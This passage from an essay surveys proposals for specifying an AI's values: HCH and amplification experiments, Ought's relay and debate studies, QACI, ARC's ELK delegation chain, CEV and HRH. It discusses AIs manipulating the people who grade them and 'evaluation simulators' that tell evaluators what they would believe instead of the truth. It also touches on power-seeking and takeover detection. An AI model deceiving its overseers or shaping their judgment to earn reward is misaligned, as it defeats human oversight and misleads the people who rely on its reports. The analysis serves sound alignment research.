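| Shortest path | How many steps is it from *x* to *y*? | 24,000 |
| Pattern sums | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

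The model learned all five, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. Direct training took tens of millions of examples, while the loop needed only thousands of demonstrations of how to divide a question. The loop used about twice as much computation per question because it also had to produce the answers it learned from.

This is good evidence that the training can be stable, which wasn't obvious because X learns from a teacher that consists largely of X, so early mistakes could have compounded. Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that the experiments are not evidence about whether humans can divide up interesting real problems, because the algorithm already contained a correct way to divide each puzzle. The model was also small and worked on made-up data, so the speeds in particular are of historical interest.

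None of the puzzles involves a value judgment, but the paper also describes a task that does: choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask some copies of X about costs, others about reliability, and others about which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. Each question divides further, for instance into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. But someone has to decide how much reliability is worth, and how to trade costs now against costs later. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these judgments from the way H combines the replies. They didn't test this example, and the results would be hard to score because there is no established correct answer for how much the comfort of future passengers should count.

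### People working on small pieces

Ought tested the idea with human volunteers. In Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns between September and November 2018. Each player built on the previous players' notes and code, then left them for someone who hadn't seen the problem before. The work never returned to an earlier player, so this was a chain of handovers.

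The 103 players started 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. The relay teams worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so some of the failures may be due to a lack of time. The work was also unevenly spread, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players, and noted that they hadn't made a rigorous comparison.

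The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never found a one-line bug that wrongly marked the first digit of a number as unused. Ten minutes wasn't enough for a player to understand the program and check it. One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, separate job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

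Players adapted by marking which notes later players could skip and by spending some turns only tidying the document. A commenter suggested a rule that every few turns one player would only organize. Copies of H would have some advantages over these strangers, since they would share habits and abbreviations and each would have a day instead of ten minutes. But the participant thought the relay felt much like returning to one's own project after a break, so familiarity may not remove the problem.

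A later experiment came closer to HCH, with separate people checking separate parts of an argument. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert used quotations to argue for the claim, sometimes through intermediate claims, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step and estimated whether it held. Ought accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

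Ought analyzed 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they saw quotations for and against it, and 69% when the argument had intermediate claims. With the settings that produced 69% accuracy, the judges accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

These figures overstate how well the method works. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought had to choose how to combine their estimates and what threshold the result had to meet. It made those choices after seeing the data, separately for each kind of argument. Another reasonable choice, the median estimate with a 75% threshold, gave only 55% accuracy with intermediate claims. Ought also said that the results don't show a significant difference between the two kinds of argument, so they can't establish that a deeper tree helps.

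Some errors came from splitting the review into short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the review made it clear that the reviewer was being rude about immature adults, but no short quotation showed this, so the critic of the claim had no good evidence to give the judge. In other cases, a reviewer made a film sound appealing over a whole paragraph without calling it good, and a fair claim failed because no single sentence supported it.

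For value questions, this is more worrying than the failures in the relay. A bug is in a particular line, where the next player could in principle find it. What makes a life or a society good may be more like the tone of a review, which a reader gets from the whole. An expert could at least read the complete review and decide what it meant, but H has no expert to consult about what the utility function should be.

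### Reporting back and handing over

In its taxonomy, Ought uses "iteration" for a chain of hand-overs and "recursion" for the use of sub-question calls. HCH is recursion with no limit on the number of calls.

The parallel with self-delegating goals can be written in two lines. If H asks sub-questions *q*₁ to *q*ₖ about the original question *q*₀, then

HCH(*q*₀) = H's answer to *q*₀ after reading HCH(*q*₁), …, HCH(*q*ₖ).

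If H replies CALL *q*₁ instead, then

Result(*q*₀) = Result(*q*₁).

A self-delegating goal may allow both kinds of call, as the 2012 proposal did, but the proposals that let H return a new query rely mainly on hand-over calls.

In the earlier example, draft A counts years of healthy life. Under HCH, H would ask one copy to find an awful world that the draft scores highly, and another to suggest a better draft. By evening H would have the sedation case and draft B, and could compare them with draft A before answering. H would also remember why draft A had seemed attractive, whereas under the hand-over rule the second copy has to recover that from the notes.

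Under HCH, though, H still has only a day to judge the replies. A hand-over chain could spend the ten-level example's 3 million years in sequence, one day per copy, with each copy starting from everything the earlier ones wrote. But the chain's first member would have to trust a conclusion reached 3 million years later without having any say in it.

The two methods differ mainly in whose judgment comes last, not in which computations they can carry out. According to Ought, either iteration or recursion can carry out any computation if the workers also have pointers, because each worker can do one step of a universal computer's work.

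Iterated amplification also differs in its use of real people, because it needs H, or a model that has learned from H, in every round of training. An AI with a formal goal gets no such training. It has to estimate what the deliberators would finally return, as P does when it predicts HCH directly. So the success of the 2018 training loop doesn't show that an AI could work out a self-delegated goal. The relay is more relevant, even though it was a small experiment with strangers, because it tested whether people can pass on unfinished work.

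Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI, lets a person answer a question over a fixed period and request another round if they need it. A commenter took this for a form of amplification and asked Leake why she didn't use strong HCH or some other scheme instead. Leake said that she had never managed to get through an explanation of iterated amplification, and that it was unclear to her how anyone would design such a scheme. QACI doesn't need one fixed in advance, because each copy decides whether to call one more copy, several, or an entirely different process for long reflection. The person inside QACI would design any amplification scheme themselves, taking as long as they like.

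She also liked that the basic setup contains no AI. She thought one could have explained it to people before the industrial revolution, given some magic for sending messages to one's past self. The deliberators would also be in no hurry, because nobody inside the hypothetical is competing with them, whereas people who run iterated amplification in the real world may have only a few rounds before somebody else builds a dangerous AI.

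Leaving the scheme open is reasonable because no one knows much about which one would work. If value questions turn out not to divide into pieces, QACI doesn't require dividing them. But the first copies would still have to design the alternative by passing notes to each other. They would be working under roughly the same conditions as the 41 programmers in a row who missed one wrong line, though each copy would have much more than ten minutes.

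## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge report and its chain of chosen successors

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a goal that passes from each person to a possible future person, usually a slightly older version of themselves. This relies on the fact that people who wake up tomorrow will know what they cared about today without needing notes. The idea takes up a few pages in the appendix of a long report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the theoretical research group that Christiano led. They wanted to know whether honest answers to simple questions would be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI, and didn't claim that their definition was precise or even desirable.

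### Honest answers to simple questions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training an AI to report what it knows about the world, including facts that no camera or other sensor shows. It covers straightforward questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the AI knows it.

The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible plan, and people pick the plan with the best predicted footage. One plan stops the thief. Another lets the thief take the diamond but leaves the camera showing a picture of it. The two videos look the same, but the AI could hardly have predicted the second without somehow representing the tampering. People would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

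Christiano and colleagues limited themselves to "narrow" questions, which already mean something to the person asking. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7. The AI may attribute this to chance, even if tiny machines in Bob's brain influenced him, because people have no better explanation for such a choice. But if she asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris", it would be plainly false to say that he answered from what he learned at school.

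The question "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far from narrow. To judge the distant future, people might need concepts they don't have yet, for instance to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. The chain of successors defines a goal without asking the AI how good an action's consequences are.

### Choosing who decides next

The chain starts with H₀, the person alive today, and an AI called M that is considering many possible actions. Each action leads to a possible world, and most of these worlds contain someone to whom H₀ could hand the decision. H₀ asks M only what happens to each candidate over the next 24 hours, then picks a favorite without trying to work out the long-run effects of trusting each one.

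In the report's example, one candidate is H₀ tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and the other is H₀ tomorrow if it doesn't. According to M, only the second candidate missed a meal, so H₀ leans toward the first, who becomes H₁.

H₁ then picks H₂ from the same set of possible worlds by asking M the same kind of question. Since H₁ is in the future, M has to predict the choice. The rule is

Hₜ₊₁ = the person whom Hₜ would most trust to decide.

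After many steps, the chain reaches a person called H_limit, and the AI takes the action it predicts H_limit would like best. By then the delegates have had time to learn about questions H₀ couldn't have judged. H₀ can therefore have preferences about things they don't yet understand by deferring to someone who will understand them.

A delegate may choose someone other than their own future self. Someone about to die would need to choose another person, and anyone may choose a person they consider wiser, or even a machine. Christiano and colleagues expected that people would usually want to think longer before delegating to someone else.

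Every link is a hand-over call, since H₀ has no further say after choosing H₁. But the handover loses much less information than in the earlier example of the utility function drafts, where the second copy had to reconstruct the first copy's reasons from a note. H₁ remembers writing the draft and why it seemed attractive. With one link a day, a 50-year chain would have about 18,250 links, and the person at the end would have lived through all of them. They could also have talked to friends and learned from events, which the lone person in the 2012 simulation could do only after programming a world. The disadvantage is that successors don't start each day with H₀'s character, as fresh copies would, so a bad year changes every successor after it.

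### Uncertainty, present needs and regret

The real world is uncertain, so H₀ has to choose among probability distributions over people instead of a single person. Suppose H₀ gives a score of 1 to a successor who had an ordinary night and 0.2 to one who was burgled, and that locking the door reduces the chance of a burglary from 10% to 1%. Locking the door then scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992, and leaving it unlocked scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

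The next choice is harder because many possible versions of H₁ now have to make it. Christiano and colleagues suggested maximizing the expected score from a randomly selected version. For example, suppose 60% of the versions give a life in the mountains 10 points and a life in the city 9, while the other 40% give the mountains 0 and the city 10. The mountains average 6 and the city 9.4, so the city wins. But if the first group gave the mountains 100 points, the mountains would average 60 and win. The method therefore requires putting the versions' scores on a common scale. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this wasn't straightforward, but believed it was possible.

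H₀ might prefer a distribution even when a single favorite is available. Out of a billion candidates, the one who looks best may look that way because of a flaw that H₀ can't see. Choosing a broad group of people who all look good makes it less likely that someone with such a flaw decides everything.

In the simple version, delegates choose successors first and an action only at the end, which works poorly for urgent problems such as a flood due next week. In a more realistic version, delegates also judge what is happening in the world at each step. H₀ already knows that the town should stay dry, and can say so while choosing who should decide about the next century. Later delegates refine both the judgment about the world and the choice of who should decide.

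Some delegates will want to undo something the AI has already done. Suppose H₅ would like to hand over to H₆ but has no food for the night because the AI let the shops close without buying any. H₅ would prefer a world in which the AI had gone shopping earlier. The AI needs this information while it can still act on it, so the definition has to let a later person's complaint count against an earlier action.

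But letting future people grade the AI's past actions gives it a reason to influence them. Making people easy to please may take much less effort than earning money in a competitive economy. Suppose that plan A makes people rich and plan B makes them satisfied with very little. If the people in each world grade the plan that produced it, A might get 7 and B 10.

Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to separate the person who evaluates a world from the people in it. Someone from another possible future would ask today's AI about both worlds and might give B a score of only 1. Changing the people in B doesn't help the AI, because they aren't grading it. But the evaluator may not want the same things as the people who have to live in the world the evaluator chooses. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still attributed much of the approach's technical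 complexity to the need for this separation.

### What the proposal assumes

Christiano and colleagues listed four assumptions that they considered critical:

- People can stay safe and fairly happy while their AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep its options open.
- It is acceptable for AIs to take care of the basics by today's moral standards and otherwise wait for future people to work out what is good. Taking care of the basics also has to be compatible with gaining resources.
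- The AI can reason about what people want and what future people will say, at least at the level of the report itself.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason about their situation at that level too.

The first two are roughly what Christiano elsewhere called strategy stealing. Whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence over the future, an AI working for people can do something similar for them. It can then keep that influence until they know how to use it.

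The second assumption is partly a value judgment, and I expect it to be the first to fail in ordinary politics, where some decisions can't wait. If a government has one year to permit or ban something irreversible, an AI that waits for wiser people has in effect chosen one of the options.

The fourth assumption has to hold for every link, and small errors could send the chain off course. Christiano and colleagues considered this risk unavoidable, because people's daily choices already affect who they will be tomorrow. An AI that works for people doesn't remove the risk, but they can still change as slowly and cautiously as they like.

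### Why Christiano gave up the 2012 design

A commenter who had criticized the 2012 proposal asked Christiano which problem with it the new version was meant to fix. Christiano's main concern, which the commenter had raised at the time, was that an AI might be capable enough to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition of utility. The new version requires easy predictions about people, along with predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to make.

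A smaller concern was that the 2012 proposal relied on hypothetical people very unlike anyone alive, who might reach different or worse conclusions. In the new version, the deliberators live in the real world, and their AI protects them. They can still hand the decision to a digital simulation if they want. Ideally they would be indistinguishable from real people, so that none of them would realize that they were in a hypothetical world whose purpose was to choose a utility function. In 2012, Christiano had worried about what that realization would do to H.

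The two versions also need different kinds of knowledge from the AI. The 2012 utility is a mathematical fact much too complex for a person to derive. To estimate it, an AI has to notice that a vast calculation resembles a real human being, and rely on that connection. Realistic methods for ELK seemed unlikely to elicit such facts. Whether somebody will eat dinner tomorrow is a much more promising question.

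The drawback is that the goal is no longer formal in the sense used earlier. It depends on M's predictions and on the set of worlds considered, and nobody has defined either mathematically.

### Improbable worlds and busy people

The first of the commenter's two objections to the new version was that the chain might lead to a person in a very improbable world. If each delegate picks a successor from a world that had a 10% chance, the tenth successor's world has a chance of one in 10 billion. To gain power, an AI only has to predict likely futures, so it might be bad at predicting one this unlikely.

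Christiano replied that he imagined delegates who were very similar to the people who would actually exist. Very alien people worried him too, because they would be hard to reason about and might behave strangely. It would also be harder for an AI to satisfy them by simply following their wishes. He added that the AI would reason about distant people only abstractly and wouldn't predict any of their statements in detail.

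This describes the delegates he hoped for, but letting H₀ pick a favorite doesn't guarantee them. Choosing among distributions helps more. If H₀ could pick any individual, the favorite might be the version who won the lottery. But if the choice is between the distributions that the AI's actions would produce, the one that results from buying a ticket also includes millions of versions who lost. The chain can still reach odd successors through actions that the AI would never take, but no longer by selecting lucky individuals.

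The second objection was that H_limit will be thinking about their own life and problems, rather than what H₀'s AI should do. To find out what H_limit thinks it should do, the AI could copy H_limit into a virtual room and explain the situation. But then the copy would know that they weren't in the real world, which the new design was supposed to avoid.

Christiano's answer was to ask each person only about their own future, much as they would give instructions to their AI. Suppose H_limit wants a hospital, but the AI can't build one because it gave away its money decades earlier. The AI records that in this world it failed to do what H_limit wanted, then considers a future in which it saved the money instead. H_limit never has to compare the two histories, and doesn't know that the AI is about to reject the one H_limit lives in.

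He conceded that the strong form of this idea probably couldn't work. As people become wiser, they may realize that something in their past was bad. If they report it, the AI may choose a different past, in which they never exist. So a selfish person would say that everything was fine.

Christiano thought any approach would have trouble if people regret how they deliberated early on, but that the problem is more specific to this approach if they regret what the AI did and hide it to protect their own world. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is "theirs" and prefer it for that reason. The AI could then never back up, and would lose its incentive to gather resources. Christiano didn't see how to restore that incentive without giving up the separation that protects people from manipulation.

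He thought that many other proposed definitions of values had even worse versions of these problems, and that approaches without indirect normativity seemed to avoid them only by being vague about what "values" means. That may well be true, but this proposal still has an internal conflict. The AI needs complaints from future people to learn that it should have saved the money, and the people with the best reason to complain may also be the ones with the most reason to keep quiet.

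### Whether planning already solves the recursion

An AI with this goal has to reason about people who choose other people, who then make further choices of the same kind. Christiano and colleagues argued that this "weird recursive" part adds little difficulty, because an unaligned AI has to reason in a similar way when it plans for resources that its future copies will use to gain more resources for still later copies. An aligned AI would then have to learn only what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

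The comparison leaves out an important difference, which a chess program makes easy to see. Every move serves the same aim as the first one, so the program can sum up a distant position with one number, its estimated chance of winning. An AI with a fixed goal can often do the same. If *V*(*s*) is the value of a situation *s*, then

*V*(*s*) = the highest expected *V*(*s′*) that any available action offers,

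where *s′* is the next situation. The same *V* appears on both sides because every copy wants the same thing.

In the human chain, H₁ may want something H₀ didn't, and what H₁ wants helps determine who H₂ is. This is like the chess program choosing a new definition of winning after every move. The program could not summarize the later part of the game in a single number unless it had some idea how the definition would change.

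The argument still works well for gathering resources, which are useful for almost anything H_limit might want. But if H_limit is equally likely to favor spending them on a forest or on a city, knowing how to plan through copies of itself won't help the AI choose, and it has to wait for people to work out the answer. Christiano and colleagues relied on this kind of waiting when they said that the AI would need to know almost nothing about what future people want, as long as it could keep them safe and act for them later.

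The difficult cases are those in which gaining influence conflicts with good deliberation. Suppose an AI could gain 10% more resources if everyone spent 20 years in sealed shelters. An aligned AI would have reason to consider how this would affect people's judgment, because these people choose the later delegates. Christiano and colleagues counted this as part of understanding people's local preferences and hoped it wouldn't be too hard, but an unaligned competitor would have no reason to do it.

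The chain also depends on conditional questions, such as how H₀ would answer next week if the AI took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues weren't sure it was reasonable to expect answers. They thought it plausible only because any AI that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities at least implicitly. They also said the questions become much harder when the AI is reasoning about other agents or its own future copies, who are weighing several options themselves. This might remain an open problem even if narrow ELK were solved. A planner can stop considering a course of action as soon as it looks weak, but a delegate might have chosen a successor in that scenario.

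So the claim is convincing about what the AI should do while it waits, but much less convincing about finding out whom the chain would select.

### A limit on training for honesty

Christiano and colleagues developed the chain assuming that someone had solved ELK, and they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Soon after the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. For every training method it had thought of, ARC could describe a case in which the AI would know the right answer but give a clearly bad one. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

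Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a limit on what feedback can achieve. They represented the problem with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which facts affect which others, what an AI can observe, and what its reward depends on. They call an AI honest if it gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, and an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer the evaluator would believe.

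Let *S* be the set of situations available for training. Their main theorem assumes that the evaluator is never wrong in *S* but is wrong in some other situation. If the training method is indifferent between AIs that perform optimally in *S*, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

The proof compares two possible goals. One rewards the AI for giving the most likely true answer, and the other rewards it for agreeing with the evaluator. Suppose experts label 1,000 videos of the vault correctly. An AI with either goal scores 1,000 out of 1,000, so nobody could tell from the scores which goal it has. The next video shows a perfect picture of a diamond that is no longer there, which would fool the experts. The honest AI reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe.

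A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, every optimal AI is dishonest, because it gets more reward by repeating them. This holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, provided that the best behavior depends on the circumstances and the AI's answer affects only its reward.

"Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training might produce either AI. This premise already contains much of the conclusion. The proof adds that both AIs exist and that perfect feedback within *S* can't distinguish them. A method might escape the theorem if something else made it favor honesty, such as examining the AI's internal workings. Christiano and colleagues had described the same failure informally in 2021 and had tried favoring AIs that answer quickly, since simulating a person takes extra work.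 They found that this helped but didn't solve the problem.

Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question asks for the value of exactly one of them, and that the AI is right about what it observes. The narrow questions in the chain fit these assumptions well. For example, "Did this person eat today?" has a clear answer in shared terms, and people could get it wrong if someone faked the footage. The theorem therefore applies to such questions, and keeping them simple doesn't avoid its result. A real AI may divide up the world in an unfamiliar way, which the theorem doesn't cover. But a method meant to work for every AI would also have to work in the easier case where the AI and its developers share the same variables.

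A single wrong answer could be enough to break the chain. H₀ asks M whether a promising candidate for H₁ is really their future self. If M is an evaluation simulator and the candidate is a convincing actor, M answers yes. The actor then chooses H₂, and H₀ has lost control of the rest of the chain. The theorem shows that good feedback alone can't guarantee the honest answers the chain depends on. It doesn't show that this failure will happen or that the definition of the chain is wrong.

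Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that learns from data in which verified facts have a different format from claims that people made. He argued that it might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, which would be enough for safety without fully solving ELK. It might be enough here too, because H₀ could choose someone else if M wouldn't confirm that a candidate was real. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems of this kind, so the proposal depends on whether the difference in format makes training more likely to produce the honest predictor.

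ARC now hopes to explain how a network's internal computations produce its behavior, and to use those explanations to predict what it will do in new situations. This approach uses the model's internals, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of achieving the group's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He expected such explanations to help detect a takeover that people would notice if they investigated. If no investigation would reveal the takeover, someone would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of observations, not just the observations. H₀ needs this because H₀ cares whether tomorrow's self eats dinner, not whether a video shows it. Christiano said ARC had spent little time on the question recently. In its 2026 overview, ARC still favors an AI that defers to its user's future self on hard questions, but describes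 choosing what to align an AI to as the most neglected part of the agenda.

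## CEV and HRH, reflection processes that may replace themselves

In the ELK chain, people choose who decides next, but they can't replace the chain with another way of deciding. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which came eight years before Christiano's formalization, lets them do that. So does HRH, a 2022 proposal that reduces a similar idea to a one-line loop.

### A first procedure that people can throw out

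*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Under CEV, an AI would estimate what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would act where those wishes strongly agreed.

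Yudkowsky called the procedure for estimating people's extrapolated wishes the dynamic. He didn't expect programmers to get it exactly right, so he wanted it to be able to "rewrite itself, or replace itself entirely". The first version only has to be good enough to work out what people would rather run. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, or code that isn't this kind of AI. If people wouldn't want their extrapolated wishes carried out, the system shuts down.

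This is a hand-over call that hands over a procedure. If D₀ is the programmers' dynamic, and people as D₀ extrapolates them would prefer D₁, then D₁ replaces D₀, which has no further role. The AI predicts what billions of people would decide, whereas H in the 2012 proposal sits at a terminal and writes a reply.

In a June 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, Yudkowsky distinguished "decide" from "want". An AI that aims to satisfy people's wants could alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He wanted the AI to treat its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide. Changing the AI's code is then one of the decisions humankind might make, so the dynamic doesn't need a special clause allowing its replacement.

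The process can easily become circular, though, if the AI should listen to people's wiser selves and those selves also define "wiser". Yudkowsky ruled this out, but allowed the definition to improve in steps. People who know more choose a first definition of wisdom. People who are wiser by that definition choose a second one, and so on until the definition stops changing. Each step uses only the results of earlier steps, so the calculation always has a starting point.

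He also wanted to track "distance", which is roughly how hard it would be to explain a conclusion to the person it came from. Conclusions from very distant selves would count for less, especially if they called for positive action, but they could still serve as warnings. For example, if people's remote descendants would value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecake.

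### Steps that are hard to undo

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of CEV's design within two days of writing it. His draft had rules for balancing people's wishes against each other, and he realized that they might be impossible to remove. If any change to the rules needs 90% support, and only 85% of people want a lower threshold, the threshold stays. He concluded that the first dynamic should avoid such rules and leave them to whatever replaced it.

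For the same reason, he rejected a version that would give each person a separate wish. People who decide jointly can later choose to split up, but if the rules only recognize separate individuals, nobody can redesign the rules. He was willing to let a successor bind everyone permanently, for example with a bill of rights that no later system could repeal, but he didn't trust himself to write one.

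A successor could also bind people in a much worse way. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20% from the process. He also thought that different starting dynamics might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. This didn't bother him much, as long as the result was a nice place to live. But that is an outside standard, and the final dynamic's approval of itself can't show that the result meets it. A critic of idealized values pointed out that someone who brainwashes a person into maximizing paperclips can probably also make them see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

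Voting theory has a formal parallel. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) describes a result by Koray about voting rules that would choose themselves if people voted on which rule to use. Voters rank the rules by the outcomes each would produce. With at least three alternatives, dictatorship is the only rule that always chooses itself, treats the alternatives equally and respects unanimous preferences. Dictatorship chooses itself because a dictator asked to pick a rule will pick the one that gives the dictator's favorite outcome.

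A result by Barbera and Jackson is more encouraging. Under their definition of stability, if one rule governs both ordinary votes and changes to the rule itself, only simple majority is stable. Neither result covers people who change their minds as they deliberate. Still, the fact that a procedure would be kept under its own rules is poor evidence that it is good.

### One person, one loop

leogao (2022), in *Humans Reflecting on HRH*, a short LessWrong post from July 29 of that year, responded to people who thought CEV couldn't simply be the output of a reflection process. Perhaps some kinds of moral progress need a more sophisticated definition. HRH, whose name contains itself just as HCH's does, is a reflection process broad enough to include any such improvement that its participants could think of.

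Each round starts with the last round's utility function and some information about the world. A person deliberates for a while, then returns an improved utility function and an improved process for the next round. They may also run experiments, use computers, or build other aligned AIs to help. If *u*ₙ is the utility function after round *n*, *p*ₙ the process for the next round and *w*ₙ the information about the world, then

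(*u*ₙ₊₁, *p*ₙ₊₁) = Run(*p*ₙ, *u*ₙ, *w*ₙ).

Suppose *p*₀ is "Hugh thinks alone for a day". He returns a draft utility function and *p*₁, "Hugh and three colleagues think for a week". They return a better draft and *p*₂, which replaces Hugh with someone they consider wiser. Two rounds later, the process might be an institute of 10,000 people with its own courts.

Everything in this process can change except Run, which executes whatever program the last round returned. A computer's circuits likewise stay the same whether it runs a chess program or a spreadsheet. Because Run never changes, this is still a single process, and its definition is fixed from the start even though nobody knows what the fifth round will look like.

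Under the self-delegation rule described earlier, H can change the question, but a copy of H always answers it. In HRH, H can also change who answers and how. But HRH has no equivalent of FINAL. Every round returns a process for another round, so a participant who thinks the work is done can only return a process that repeats the current utility function forever.

### The case for "best achievable"

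leogao claimed that HRH is the best achievable reflection process "up to constant factors". The argument is short. Suppose you could come up with a better process. The version of you inside HRH would also come up with it, and would use it for the next round. The same goes for a better person to do the reflecting, better starting conditions, or better protection against random errors. leogao admitted that this may feel like cheating, but argued that people always have to use their current way of thinking to find a better one.

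In computer science, "up to constant factors" means ignoring any fixed multiple in the resources used, such as one program always taking three times as long as another. leogao doesn't say which resource the phrase refers to here, but the natural reading is the work of finding and setting up the better process. If Hugh needs 30 years to invent it, HRH starts 30 years behind but then does just as well.

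A similar argument works for Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. The interpreter exists, and the definition covers every program, including those that use it. By contrast, HRH runs only the process chosen in the last round. A better process may exist without anyone in HRH choosing it, so leogao's argument depends on what the participants do.

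The simulated people first have to think of the better process. An idea that occurs to someone in the real world may not occur to them in HRH, because ideas often depend on accidents. Yudkowsky began thinking about models of this kind when he read Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. A simulated Yudkowsky without that book might have spent the time on something else. More time and a good library would help, and HRH allows both. But leogao conceded that there might be better versions of CEV that people could never think of, even with every tool they could build, and the word "achievable" excludes these versions.

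Recognizing a better process may be harder than inventing one. A commenter in a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* imagined one society whose values move from A to B and another whose values move from B to A. Each society would look back and see moral progress. People in HRH could likewise call each change an improvement and eventually return to the process they started with.

Experts can also miss serious flaws in a process they like. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, uses Bostrom's "parliamentary model" to explain how a minority could protect what it cares strongly about. Representatives of different views bargain over decisions in this model. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a warning, crediting Thomas Cederborg, about the model's original version, which gives each participant a random chance of becoming dictator if bargaining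 fails.

Suppose 1% of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while the other 99% would each create a world worth 1. If bargaining fails, the 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to accept 0 by giving the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

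Trying many designs may not help. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts to define CEV, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. HRH could go through thousands of attempts, with the participants checking each one by their standards at the time.

### A judge who dislikes criticism

Even if the participants can recognize a better process, they might adopt a worse one first and never get back. Suppose Hugh begins with one critic who looks for mistakes in his reasoning. He could also work with two critics or with none. He thinks a process is good if he feels confident when the day ends.

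| Process | Hugh's confidence | Conclusions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 40% |
| One critic | 70% | 20% |
| Two critics | 60% | 10% |

Hugh has thought of all three options, but he chooses between them by how confident each one makes him, so he dismisses the critic. The next day he makes the same comparison, with nobody to point out its flaw, and again chooses to work alone. Working alone now leads him to endorse working alone, although 40% of the conclusions he reaches that way are wrong.

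If Hugh had been unable to change the process, he would have kept his one critic and been wrong only 20% of the time. HRH can therefore do worse than the process it began with. The two-critic process would have been better still, and someone who knew what was in the last column of the table could have set it up for him.

The argument still proves that Hugh can't object to HRH by naming a process he would choose for himself, because he could choose it inside HRH. If he would at some point find a process, prefer it and adopt it, HRH would from then on work exactly as that process does. In the example, he would dismiss the critic outside HRH too. "Best achievable" then means the best that Hugh's own choices lead to, which may be much worse than what a different person could achieve, or what he could achieve if someone else made the first choice.

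This is a reasonable answer to people who say that moral progress must involve something beyond reflection. If they can explain what is missing and convince Hugh, he can add it. It does little to reassure people who distrust Hugh's judgment. leogao expected some readers to think HRH would obviously be aligned if someone could build it, and others to mutter, "have you ever met a human?" leogao doesn't claim in the post that HRH is guaranteed to arrive at human values.

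An outside check could prevent some bad choices. Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. Arbital describes a more elaborate check in which extrapolated versions of the AI's builders get a single vote on the result for everyone. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's reasoning that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If they also reject the second result, the AI shuts down.

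But giving Hugh a veto over his successors wouldn't help in the example, because he likes the bad process. The veto holder needs better judgment than Hugh, or at least different weaknesses. A veto could also block progress along with mistakes. Yudkowsky imagined Americans in 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified by the abolition of slavery, and even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

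One commenter on HRH objected that not every goal of this kind has to approximate a line of people delegating to the future. In the ELK proposal, a later delegate who has no food can count that against the AI's earlier decision not to go shopping. HRH could adopt this scheme in round 50, but it couldn't apply it retroactively to the first 49 rounds.

### Acting before the reflection ends

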